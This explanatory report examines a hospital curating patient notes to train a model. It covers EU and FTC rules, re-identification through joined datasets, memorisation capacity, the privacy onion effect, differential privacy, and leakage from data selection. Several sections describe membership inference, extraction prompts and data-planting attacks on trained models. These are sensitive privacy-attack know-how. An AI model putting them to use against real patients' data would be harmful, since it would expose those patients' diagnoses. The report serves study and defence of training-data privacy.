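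The same amendment introduced Article 4a, which comes close to writing the curated subset and access list into law. It allows developers to process especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, then put technical limits on re-use, give only authorised people access, document that access, and keep the data from other parties. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An earlier version covered only developers of high-risk systems, but the Parliament and Council extended it to other developers and to organisations that use high-risk systems. The hospital could therefore use patients' ethnicity to check whether the model writes worse letters for some groups, but it could not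 rely on Article 4a to train the model.

The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a new article confirming that developers may train AI on personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest", an existing legal ground that does not require consent. The EU's member governments, which negotiate through the Council, at first resisted, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes a compromise text of 15 April 2026 that rejected the article. But in October they agreed on a position that would allow such training, with a right to object, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. As of December 2026, Article 5 therefore still applies in its original form.

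### Orders to delete models

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, brings cases over unfair or deceptive business practices and breaches of a children's online privacy law. Since 2021, several of its settlements have required companies to delete models as well as data.

| Case | What the FTC alleged | Data to delete | Models to delete |
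|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Trained face recognition on photos that users had uploaded for storage, and kept photos from closed accounts | Photos and videos from closed accounts, and face measurements taken without express consent | All face recognition models and algorithms developed with users' photos or videos |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's weight, diet and activity data without proper notice to parents and their consent | Data collected unlawfully from children under 13 | Models and algorithms developed with that data |
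| Amazon Alexa (2023) | Kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and failed to carry out some deletion requests fully | Inactive child profiles, and certain voice recordings and location data | None, but Amazon may not use data covered by deletion requests to create or improve models |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Used unreliable face recognition to flag shoppers as suspected thieves | Images collected for the system | Models and algorithms derived from those images |

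Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, between 2017 and 2019 the company extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public images to build four datasets. It used the resulting technology in its app and in services for business customers. This was a clear change of purpose, and a reviewer who checked what the company had told its users should have rejected the datasets.

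WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered weight-loss coaching to children as young as eight through its Kurbo app. It collected their data without valid consent, so choosing a smaller subset would not have made the data lawful. WW paid a $1.5 million penalty.

In the Alexa case, the FTC objected mainly to how long Amazon kept children's voice recordings. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand them. Amazon paid $25 million. OWASP's idea of minimisation covers both the amount of data and how long it is stored. A project that starts with a suitable subset can still overuse it by keeping it too long.

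The FTC announced a settlement with Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, on the same day as the Alexa settlement. The agency alleged that Ring had given all its employees, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, access to customers' videos whether or not their work required it. One employee watched thousands of videos of women in private parts of their homes. Ring had also used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent. The settlement required Ring to delete models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Letting fewer people view the videos would have addressed the spying, but not the lack of consent to training.

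The case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, is the most important later one because it extended the remedy beyond missing consent. The FTC alleged that the company had used low-quality images in its face recognition system and had not properly tested the system's accuracy, and that staff followed or accused innocent customers as a result. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to tell outside firms to delete the images and anything they had derived from them. To comply with such an order, a company has to know where its models went as well as which data they used.

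All five cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced a company to delete its models after a full trial. The Everalbum order was still strict, covering models developed "in whole or in part" with the users' data. If similar wording applied to the hospital, it could have to delete a model trained on 200,000 notes because 50 were used without permission. A detailed manifest would not prevent that, but the hospital could use it to show that those notes were never used in its other models.

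In Europe, regulators may also be able to have a model deleted. The European Data Protection Board, which represents national privacy regulators, wrote in a December 2024 opinion that they could order a developer to erase an unlawfully processed dataset or the model itself. Under the same opinion, however, if the developer can show that running the finished model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that later use, even if the training was unlawful.

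### How overuse returns after approval

Projects usually change after reviewers first see them. The hospital might add outpatient notes in version 1.1 and psychiatric notes in version 1.2, each time for a plausible reason. Five increases of 25% would take the subset from 200,000 notes to about 610,000. If reviewers compare each version only with the one before it, they may never consider whether the original task needs three times as many notes. They should compare every version with the one first approved, and ask for a new approval when the purpose has changed.

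Reusing a trained model is harder to notice, because nobody has to open the notes again. The hospital might adapt its letter-drafting model to suggest billing codes or to predict which patients will return. The data store's logs would show nothing unusual, and a perfect access list on the notes would not prevent this reuse. The hospital would have to apply the same limits on use to the model and control who can run or copy it.

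Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a May 2026 draft rule on sensitive data in AI development. If erasing the data would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the organisation would have to protect the data against processing for other purposes. This would extend a form of purpose limitation from the dataset to the model.

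People can also lose track of a restriction when they transform data. A developer might replace names with codes, turn the notes into a table of diagnoses, and store the table as a "new" dataset with no stated purpose. The Everalbum settlement covered this kind of derived data, in the form of face measurements computed from photos. European law generally still treats coded data as personal if someone can link it back to an individual by reasonable means. The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, but the member governments kept the existing one and added standards for replacing identifiers with codes, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The table should therefore inherit the notes' permitted use and access list.

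Joining two approved subsets can reveal something that neither contains. Suppose the hospital has removed names and addresses from the 200,000 discharge notes but left the ward, discharge date, sex, year of birth and diagnosis. A second project, on bed planning, is approved to use a table of all adult discharges over the same four years. The table gives the ward, discharge date, sex, year of birth and postcode, but not the diagnosis.

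If the group discharges 300 adults a day from 40 wards, each patient shares a ward and date with six or seven others on average. With two sexes and about 80 possible birth years, there are 160 combinations. If patients were spread evenly across them, the expected number of others with the same combination would be:

6.5 × (1/160) ≈ 0.04

About 96% of the patients would then have a unique match. The real figure would be lower because some wards treat mostly one sex or age group, but a developer with access to both subsets could still attach postcodes to most of the 200,000 diagnoses. In a thinly populated area, a postcode and birth year may be enough to identify the patient.

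The developer in this example opens only approved files, and every fingerprint matches. To prevent the join, the hospital could keep any one person or program from reading both subsets. It could also make the shared fields less precise, for instance by replacing the exact discharge date with the month. If a project needs the combined table, reviewers should assess it as a new dataset, because they did not consider what the two subsets reveal together when they approved each one.

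### Strict limits or broad reuse?

Medical research gives the best argument for using data beyond its first purpose. In 2020, researchers used the British platform OpenSAFELY to analyse the records of about 17 million adults in England to find out who was most likely to die of COVID-19. Doctors had written most of those records before the disease existed, so patients could not have consented to that study. Asking millions of people afterwards would have taken time, and those who replied might have differed from those who didn't. OpenSAFELY reduced the privacy risk by replacing direct identifiers with codes and running the researchers' programs where the records were already stored instead of giving out copies.

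Article 5 of the GDPR already does not treat further use of data for scientific research as incompatible with the original purpose, provided that the organisation applies safeguards. A 2026 working paper from the Council of the EU would make explicit that researchers need no additional compatibility test. It would also define research by principles that include independence, public benefit and results that others can verify. Without such a definition, a company could call ordinary product development "research". Developing the hospital's letter-drafting tool would probably not count as research merely because the developers run experiments.

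A British case shows why critics want strict limits even in hospitals. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google's AI company DeepMind about 1.6 million patient records to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. The UK's privacy regulator concluded in 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law. It found that patients would not have expected this use and that the trust had not shown that the test required so many records.

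Commercial AI is more sharply disputed. The industry group EAIF (2026) supports the Commission's proposal on legitimate interest and says that legal uncertainty has led European companies to train models outside the EU, with no benefit to the people whose data they use. It adds that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those people's rights, and that people could still object. noyb's *AI* (2026), from an Austrian privacy organisation, argues that the governments' October version would assume a company's interest prevails whenever it processes data "in the context of AI", even if the data is decades old and the person was never a customer. It also says the right to object adds little, because the GDPR already provides it.

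The two groups are describing different drafts, but they disagree about whether anyone would still have to make a real case-by-case assessment. If companies can presume the result of that assessment, "permitted" will exclude very little data. Even then, an organisation with a legal ground to train on personal data must still comply with Article 5 and limit the data to what the task needs. Parliament may also insist on stronger protection. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a June draft from its committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for individuals' rights.

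The European Health Data Space, an EU law adopted in 2025, combines broad reuse of health data with tight controls on access. It will let researchers and companies apply for permits to use the data for purposes that include training algorithms. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. A permit will specify the purpose and the data, and users will work in a secure environment from which they may download only non-personal data. Patients can opt out, and the law bans uses such as setting insurance premiums. Users could presumably download a model trained in the secure environment only if it contained no personal data, which depends on how much of its training data it has memorised.

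## How much does it reduce what a trained model can disclose?

A curated subset strongly protects the notes the hospital leaves out but does little to protect the 200,000 it approves. An approved note may even be easier to detect in a model trained on a small subset than in one trained on the whole archive.

### What exclusion protects

A model cannot memorise a note it never trained on, but it may still learn the note's content from approved notes. Doctors often paste text from one note into the next (copy-forward). A discharge note may quote a specialist's letter, and a drug listed in an approved note may indicate a diagnosis recorded only in an excluded one.

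Suppose the approved notes were a random 2% of the archive, and each patient had 20 notes in it. The chance that at least one of a patient's notes enters the training would be:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

About 166,000 of the archive's 500,000 patients would have at least one note in the subset, even though the hospital had excluded 98% of the notes. If a doctor had copied a diagnosis into all 20 notes of one of these patients, excluding 19 of those notes would not keep the diagnosis from the model.

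Near-copies in the training data can preserve much of an excluded record's content. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), researchers added close variants of a picture to the training data and then tried to detect the picture itself. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score for telling whether the exact picture had been used fell from 0.35 to 0.14. But they could still detect its content with a score of 0.60 when only the variants were included. A hospital that tested for an excluded note in this way might correctly conclude that the file was never used, even though the model held most of its contents.

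Patients with no notes in the training data are much safer. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of American family practices. They gave it a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, and had it write a note. They scored how well these notes separated patients with a sensitive diagnosis from patients without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six diagnoses, the average score was 0.74 for patients in the training data and about 0.52 for similar patients outside it. For HIV, the scores were 0.82 and about 0.50. The scores count only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis.

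This suggests that the hospital should select patients rather than individual notes. It could fill the subset with all 20 notes of 10,000 patients, leaving the other 490,000 with no notes in the training data. However, the chosen patients' details could be repeated up to 20 times, which makes memorisation more likely.

### Does excluded knowledge stay out?

Someone could also put excluded information back after training, by fine-tuning the model on it or including it in a prompt. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

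Their filter had two steps. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with at least two of the terms then went to a classifier trained on labelled examples, which decided whether to remove them. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage of pretraining, where it removed about 5% of documents, compared with 9.4% for the strictest version.

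O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion *tokens* (words and word fragments). The filtered models did no better than chance on the excluded biology in a test that scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the excluded subject, for up to 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading suppression method, but did not restore knowledge of the biology in the filtered models.

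O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. This attack matters less for the hospital, because anyone able to fine-tune the model on the excluded notes would already have those notes.

Information supplied in the prompt is a more practical problem. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from scientific abstracts, then supplied each question with the abstract containing its answer. The filtered models could use the abstracts and answered well, as did the unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. If the hospital's letter-writing software searches the archive and pastes older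 notes into the prompt, the model can repeat them regardless of what it trained on. Preventing that would require limits on who may query the model and what the software may look up.

The experiment tested one subject, mostly with multiple-choice questions, on models that had not been trained as chatbots. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. A patient's diagnosis is such a fact. However, their filter looked for the subject wherever it appeared, whereas the hospital's rule only leaves out certain files. To get similar protection, the hospital would have to search the approved notes for details of excluded patients, such as a son's illness recorded in his mother's family history.

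### What a model can reproduce from approved notes

An *extraction* attack gets a model to reproduce its training text, often by supplying the words that came just before it. Membership inference only tests whether a note was in the training data, which is usually easier. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that membership inference succeeded more often than extraction in every comparison, and in some cases scored 0.97 when the researchers could extract nothing.

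In Ronaghi and colleagues' extraction test on medical notes, the prompt gave five details that might all appear on an appointment reminder, and 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one run of 30 tokens copied from that patient's records. Those notes drew on an average of 2.8 of the patient's original notes, although the prompt described only the latest visit. Matching text made up 4.8% of the output when the attacker had only public facts such as age, sex and occupation, and 85.6% when the attacker also had the opening parts of the latest note.

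About 36% of the copied tokens after the five-detail prompt were harmless template text, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. The experiment made leakage more likely than it might be in practice, because the researchers left names in the notes and chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. They also did not train the model further as a chatbot, and that training might have suppressed copying.

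Even so, their dataset was less than twice the size of the hospital's approved subset, and the model made only three passes over it. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on far less data, 10,000 patient samples, still reproduced more than 3,000 pieces of protected health information, such as identifying details. Cutting the hospital's subset from 200,000 notes to 10,000 would protect the 190,000 removed, but the remaining notes could still leak.

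### Repetition and model size

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the effect of repetition by planting invented secrets in a fine-tuning set. Some were random eight-digit numbers, similar to patient identifiers. Each number had about 90 million possible values, or 26.4 bits of information. The researchers trained a small model for three passes and calculated how many of those bits it had stored.

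| Appearances in the dataset | Times seen in training | Bits stored, on average | Roughly equivalent to choosing among |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 4 million numbers |
| 4 | 12 | 18.9 | 180 numbers |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 6 numbers |

A patient number that appeared in one note would therefore remain hard to guess, but copying it into 16 notes would nearly reveal it. The hospital can lower this risk by removing patient numbers from the text and deleting passages copied from earlier notes. Ronaghi and colleagues found that, of the revealing, patient-specific passages their model reproduced, 37.5% appeared in more than one of the patient's notes.

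How much a model can disclose also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a program rewards the correct ones. The model stored none of the secrets, because it almost never produced one by chance and so was almost never rewarded for one. A hospital that trains a model on real letters as examples of what to write is using the method from the original experiment, in which the model stored most of the secrets.

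Larger models often memorise more. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested Meta's Llama 2 models on *The Great Gatsby*. The 70-billion-parameter version had an extraction rate of 20.9%, compared with at most 2.5% for smaller versions. The 20.9% includes passages the model would produce only some of the time. When the researchers always took the model's most likely next token, the rate for the largest version fell to 7.2%, so a single attempt at each passage can miss much of what a model has memorised.

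Model size is only one influence on memorisation. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that the model with 1 billion parameters memorised less than the larger ones, but the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion differed only slightly. Google found no personal information in the memorised text from any of them. But these models were trained on enormous general collections, where any one document is a tiny part of the data, whereas the hospital would be fine-tuning on a small set of similar notes about identifiable people.

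### How much could fit?

Morris and colleagues estimated the most that a model can memorise by training it on random tokens. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits of information, and a sequence of 64 carried 704. Random sequences have no grammar or other pattern to learn. If a trained model allows a program to compress a sequence to 100 bits, the model must have stored the other 604:

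bits memorised = bits needed without the model − bits needed with the model

The researchers added up these bits over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling each parameter's numerical precision increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits. Suppose the hospital's notes average 500 tokens, and each token carries 4 bits that the model could not predict from general patterns in medical language.

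| | Curated subset | Candidate pool |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 200,000 | 10 million |
| Tokens | 100 million | 5 billion |
| Information | 0.4 billion bits | 20 billion bits |
| Share that could fit in the model | All of it, nine times over | 18% |

The conclusion does not depend much on the length of the notes. Ronaghi and colleagues used notes that averaged about 2,600 tokens, and at that length the subset would contain roughly 2.1 billion bits and still fit.

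The calculation shows a drawback of making a dataset smaller, because a model that has to leave out most of the detail in the full pool has room for every approved note in the subset. Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern in membership inference when they trained models with about 1.6 billion parameters on datasets of different sizes. The attack scored 0.96 with about 1.2 billion tokens of training text, 0.71 with 4.9 billion and 0.55 with 10.9 billion, where 0.5 is guessing. The middle dataset was almost as large as the hospital's pool, and the smallest was twelve times the size of the hospital's subset.

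By this measure, restricting the data protects the 9.8 million excluded notes but leaves the 200,000 approved ones somewhat more exposed. The hospital would still disclose far fewer notes overall, but that reduction doesn't help the patients whose notes were approved.

### Limits of the estimate

Capacity is an upper limit, and a model trained on real text may store much less. Morris and colleagues found that their models memorised individual examples until they reached capacity, then relied increasingly on general patterns. A model also does not divide its capacity equally among examples. The 18% figure for the pool is an average, and the model might store nearly all of an unusual note but hardly any of a routine one.

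Morris and colleagues measured the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter on models with up to 20 million parameters, trained for a million steps, and extended it to larger models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for a different task, memorising random labels. Models might store more with a better training method, so neither figure is an upper limit. At 0.78 bits per parameter, the hospital's model could hold 0.78 billion bits, still nearly twice what the subset contains.

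Fine-tuning adds further uncertainty, because the supplier's model already holds information from pretraining and nobody knows how much of its capacity the hospital's notes could take over. Many organisations also fine-tune only a small added part called an *adapter* and leave the original parameters unchanged. Tan and colleagues found that LoRA, a common type of adapter, stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per adapter parameter, compared with 3.95 bits per parameter when they fine-tuned the whole of the same small model.

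They estimate that a typical adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters would have about 40 million parameters of its own. At 2 bits each, these could hold 80 million bits, or a fifth of the information in the hospital's subset. That is 400 bits per note, more than enough for a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis. An adapter therefore limits how much text the model can memorise but does not rule out storing the most sensitive part. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the models Tan and colleagues tested, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and an attacker might not be able to extract everything an adapter holds.

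### Approved records can become more exposed

In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) tested whether a smaller training set protects privacy. One method they studied was the *coreset*, a small part of a dataset chosen to train a model almost as well as the whole. They selected 20,000 of the 50,000 small labelled training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset.

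The researchers put wrong labels on some pictures to measure the risk to the most exposed records. A model can learn a wrong label only by memorising the picture, so it is easy to detect that these pictures were in the training data. The researchers then measured how many they could identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the pictures that had not been in training.

| Training method | Accuracy of the model | Mislabelled pictures detected |
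|---|---|---|
| All the data, no protection | 94.78% | 100% |
| Coreset of pictures that models tend to forget | 92.57% | 72.94% |
| Differential privacy, tuned for accuracy | 90.36% | 9.31% |
| Differential privacy, with stronger protection | 83.26% | 0.40% |

The coreset appears to reduce leakage by about a quarter, but almost all of that reduction came from leaving pictures out. The selection method picked 74% of the mislabelled pictures, and the attack identified nearly all of those. Random selection picked only about 40% of the mislabelled pictures, but it produced a less accurate model, at 90.56%. Methods that look for informative examples tend to choose unusual ones, which are the easiest to detect.

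Zhao and Zhang also found that some ordinary pictures were very safe when the model trained on the full dataset but much easier to detect when it trained on the coreset. The same might happen to a hospital note. A note describing a rare disease may have dozens of similar notes around it in a dataset of 10 million but none in a subset of 200,000.

An average across records would hide this problem. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence that fully exposes one record and protects all the others. Testing the defence on more records improves the average, but the exposed person is no safer. The hospital should therefore report results for its most unusual notes separately.

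### The privacy onion effect

A developer might try removing the most exposed notes. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, using the same 50,000 pictures. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data to measure how easily an attacker could tell whether each picture had been used in training. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures and measured again.

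Before the more exposed pictures were removed from the training set, the attack detected 1.5% of all training pictures at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed ones. After the removal, it was expected to detect 0.1% of the remaining pictures but detected 0.6%, so some pictures that had previously been safe were now exposed.

The researchers tested several simpler explanations for the effect. Measurement error was too small to explain it, since two independent sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical scores. The smaller dataset was not the cause, because removing 5,000 random pictures made almost no difference. The effect remained after they deleted duplicates. Freed-up space in the model did not explain it either, since filling that space with 5,000 unrelated, randomly labelled pictures did not restore the protection.

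The best explanation is that a record's exposure depends on the similar records around it. For ten pictures that had become much easier to detect, removing 25 chosen neighbours produced more than half of the increase caused by removing all 5,000. If the hospital excludes psychiatric notes, a general medical note that mentions a suicide attempt may become one of the few of its kind left, and so more exposed.

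Later tests have mostly supported the onion effect, with some exceptions. In *MIST* (2023), researchers removed the most exposed pictures from another dataset and calculated that the ratio of correct detections to false alarms should fall from 25.65 to 20.65, but it rose to 26.53. *Curation Leaks* (2026), which concerns leaks from the selection process itself, reports a strong effect with one selection method. With another, removing the most exposed 5% of records had almost the same effect as removing records at random.

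Defences that also add noise during training seem less prone to shifting risk onto other records. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes a method that gives the most exposed records less weight and adds noise to every training step. Risk fell for both those records and the rest, with no visible shift between the two groups, though the method's developers did not examine this in detail. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), researchers combined a filter with differentially private training on images of handwritten digits, and the other records were much less exposed than the test record had been before filtering.

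### What differential privacy adds

Differential privacy limits the influence of every included record, whether or not anyone has identified it as unusual. The usual training method, DP-SGD, calculates how each example would shift the model's parameters and shrinks any shift that exceeds a fixed size. It then combines the shifts from a large batch of examples and adds random noise, so that the result would look much the same without any one of them.

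The formula introduced earlier puts a limit on membership inference. In practice developers also allow a tiny extra probability, δ, that the basic promise does not cover:

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of excluded records can detect at most about 0.74% of included records, however unusual they are. The coreset attack detected 72.94% of the mislabelled pictures at the same false-alarm rate.

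Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) shows that differential privacy can work for a language model. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model this way from the start, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion. To test for memorisation, Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training samples and checked whether the model produced the next 50. The test found no exact or approximate copies. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some memorisation.

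The loss in accuracy was large. VaultGemma scored 11% on a test of general knowledge and 52% on easy science questions, compared with 40% and 71% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Google compares its performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Training used batches of about 518,000 sequences, because a large batch makes the noise matter less. The hospital's whole subset has only 200,000 notes, so the hospital would have to accept more noise or a weaker guarantee.

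The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. In VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Repeated sequences count separately, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For the hospital, a guarantee for each note would be weak for a patient with several notes. If each note has a guarantee of ε = 2, five notes together have ε = 10, and e^ε rises from 7.4 to about 22,000. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the formula then gives no useful limit. The hospital should apply the guarantee to each patient and limit how many notes each patient contributes, which again means more noise or less data.

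Differential privacy during fine-tuning would protect only the hospital's own notes. The supplier's model might already have memorised personal information, and Google warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. Starting from a model like VaultGemma would reduce that risk, but it is much less capable. Even then, the finished model could learn from many patients that a certain drug is usually prescribed for HIV, and reveal the likely diagnosis of anyone whose prescription appears in a prompt.

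## Can choosing the subset itself leak information?

It can, if the decision to include one record depends on other records. The selected subset then contains clues about data that was never used in training.

Two situations are easy to confuse, and each has a different secret to protect. If the hospital trains a model only on public medical articles but uses its private notes to decide which articles suit the task, the secret is whether a patient's note helped to guide the choice. If it picks the training notes from its own archive, as it does for the discharge letters, the secret is whether a note was in the archive at all, even if the hospital rejected it.

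### Private notes that guide the choice of public articles

Developers often have a small private dataset that represents their task, such as patient notes, and a huge public one that mostly doesn't. They commonly score each public item by its similarity to the private data and train only on the highest scorers. This seems safe for the patients because the model never trains on their notes. *Curation Leaks* tested whether the selection itself can reveal information about the private data.

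One of the two selection methods in the study gives each public item x the score

s(x) = max over t in T of cos(f(x), f(t))

Here T is the private set, and f is a program that turns an item into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow, and similar items have arrows pointing in similar directions. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each public item's score is therefore its similarity to the closest private record.

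Suppose the hospital can use only one of two articles and draws the arrows on a flat page. The arrows for notes A, B and C point at 0°, 20° and 90°. The arrow for an article on heart failure points at 35°, and the arrow for one on a rare kidney disease points at 100°.

| Article | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
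| Kidney disease | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

The hospital picks the heart failure article if note C is left out and the kidney article, by a narrow margin, if it is included. Anyone who knows the three notes and sees that the hospital picked the kidney article can conclude that note C was in the private set.

The researchers did this with 12.8 million captioned web images as the public data. Six image datasets served as the private data: three of everyday objects and animals, one of food, one of satellite images and one of tissue slides.

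The scores leaked the most. Each score equals the similarity to exactly one private record, so an attacker with a list of candidate records can look for the one that matches. The attacker can also rule out any candidate that would have produced a higher score. In one test, the attack detected 98.4% of 1,000 private CIFAR-10 pictures at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A private record that is not the closest match for any public item has no effect on the scores. This was true of 98.3% of the tissue slides, but only 34.2% of the pictures in STL-10, one of the everyday-object sets. Removing the most exposed records makes others more exposed, which is called the privacy onion effect. In one test, the most exposed 5% of the private pictures were the closest matches for 31.1% of the public ones. After they were removed, other private pictures became the closest matches, and more than 80% became more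 exposed.

An attacker who sees only which public items the developer picked, without their scores, can still learn about the private data. The attacker guesses the private set, runs the selection, compares the result with the real one and adjusts the guess. After about ten rounds, this method identified the private records that had influenced the selection.

The other method, TRAK, estimates how much each public item would help a model with each private record and averages the results. Each of n private records contributes only 1/n of the score, so larger private sets should hide individuals better. But with 1,000 private pictures, an attacker who saw the scores detected all of them. The evidence for larger sets is inconsistent. In its main results, the paper describes attacks on TRAK's scores as close to guessing, but an appendix lists an attack score of about 0.94 (0.5 is guessing) for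 25,000 private pictures.

The size of the private set matters less for the closest-match method. In a larger set, more records have no influence, but the ones that do are just as exposed. Organizations usually turn to public data because their private set is small, so a clinic with 300 notes on a rare disease would be in the riskiest position under either method.

### Leaks through the finished model

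An attacker who can only query the finished model has a harder task and must first plant items in the public data, which is realistic if the developer collects that data from the web. The attacker designs each item so that the selection process will probably pick it only if a particular private record is present. The attacker also gives each item an odd caption that leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on it.

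This attack detected up to 21.4% of 100 private satellite images at a false-alarm rate of 1% under closest-match selection. TRAK leaked more than closest-match selection when the private set was small, and much less as the set grew.

Five planted pictures left a measurable trace even among a million training pictures. After confirming this, the researchers counted how often the selection picked planted pictures, and did not train a new model for every test. The 21.4% figure therefore holds only if an attacker can read each trace correctly.

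### Differentially private curation

Developers can also apply differential privacy by adding random noise to the selection. The researchers tested this on both methods' scores, again at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where guessing would detect 1% of the private pictures.

| Privacy setting | Detected, closest match | Detected, TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.4% | 100% |
| ε = 1,000 | 85.9% | 100% |
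| ε = 100 | 5.4% | 33.2% |
| ε = 10 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| ε = 2 | 1.1% | 1.3% |

These results are encouraging, but the low figures at ε = 10 show only that one attack failed, because the formal guarantee sets no useful limit at that value. The researchers also prepared that attack using scores without noise, so an attacker who allowed for the noise might do better.

Another problem with the closest-match version is that its formula sets the noise for the score of only one public item. If a developer releases 12.8 million scores, each one discloses a little, and the stated ε does not cover their combined disclosure. It would be safer to average the private embeddings, add noise to the average once, and compare every public item with the result, because all the scores would then come from the same protected average. Averaging without noise cut detection from 98.4% to 1.6%, but it offers no guarantee.

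*Curation Leaks* does not establish how much the noise harms the quality of the selected data, but an earlier project gives some reason for optimism. In *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning* (2023), Yu, Gopi and colleagues treated the emails of the American energy company Enron as private data and a large collection of web text as public data. They used differential privacy to train a program to tell the two apart, and kept the web text that looked most like email. They pretrained small language models on this text and then fine-tuned them on the emails, again with differential privacy.

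The selection step had an ε of 0.7, and the whole process had an ε of 7.3. A model with 82 million parameters matched a conventionally pretrained model with 124 million. Yu and colleagues report that the method has since helped train a text-prediction model for commercial use. Their privacy guarantee, like VaultGemma's, covers a passage of text rather than a person.

### When the hospital picks from its own archive

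In the running example, the 200,000 approved notes are *included*, the other 9.8 million in the archive are *excluded*, and notes that were never in the archive are *outside*. In ordinary membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a note was among the 200,000. The attacker could also try to determine whether it was among the 10 million notes in the archive. Researchers call being in that larger set *participation in selection*.

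Knowing that someone is in a general hospital's candidate pool reveals only that they were a patient. It reveals much more if the pool consists of people who took an HIV test, volunteered for a clinical trial or applied for welfare. Their presence in the pool is just as sensitive even if their records are rejected for training.

*Data Lineage Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who has the included records but no access to the model. The attacker also has a mixture of excluded and outside records and tries to tell the two kinds apart. The attacker adds batches from the mixture to the included records, reruns the selection and counts how often it rejects each record. Outside records mostly had low counts, while the counts for excluded records varied more.

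The researchers tested 12 selection methods on three sets of pictures, keeping between 20% and 80% of the data. When the attack had to label every picture, its accuracy was between 50.0% and 69.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Other versions labelled only the pictures with the most informative counts, and a few of these versions were right every time. Such an attack could expose some people with near certainty while revealing nothing about most of the others.

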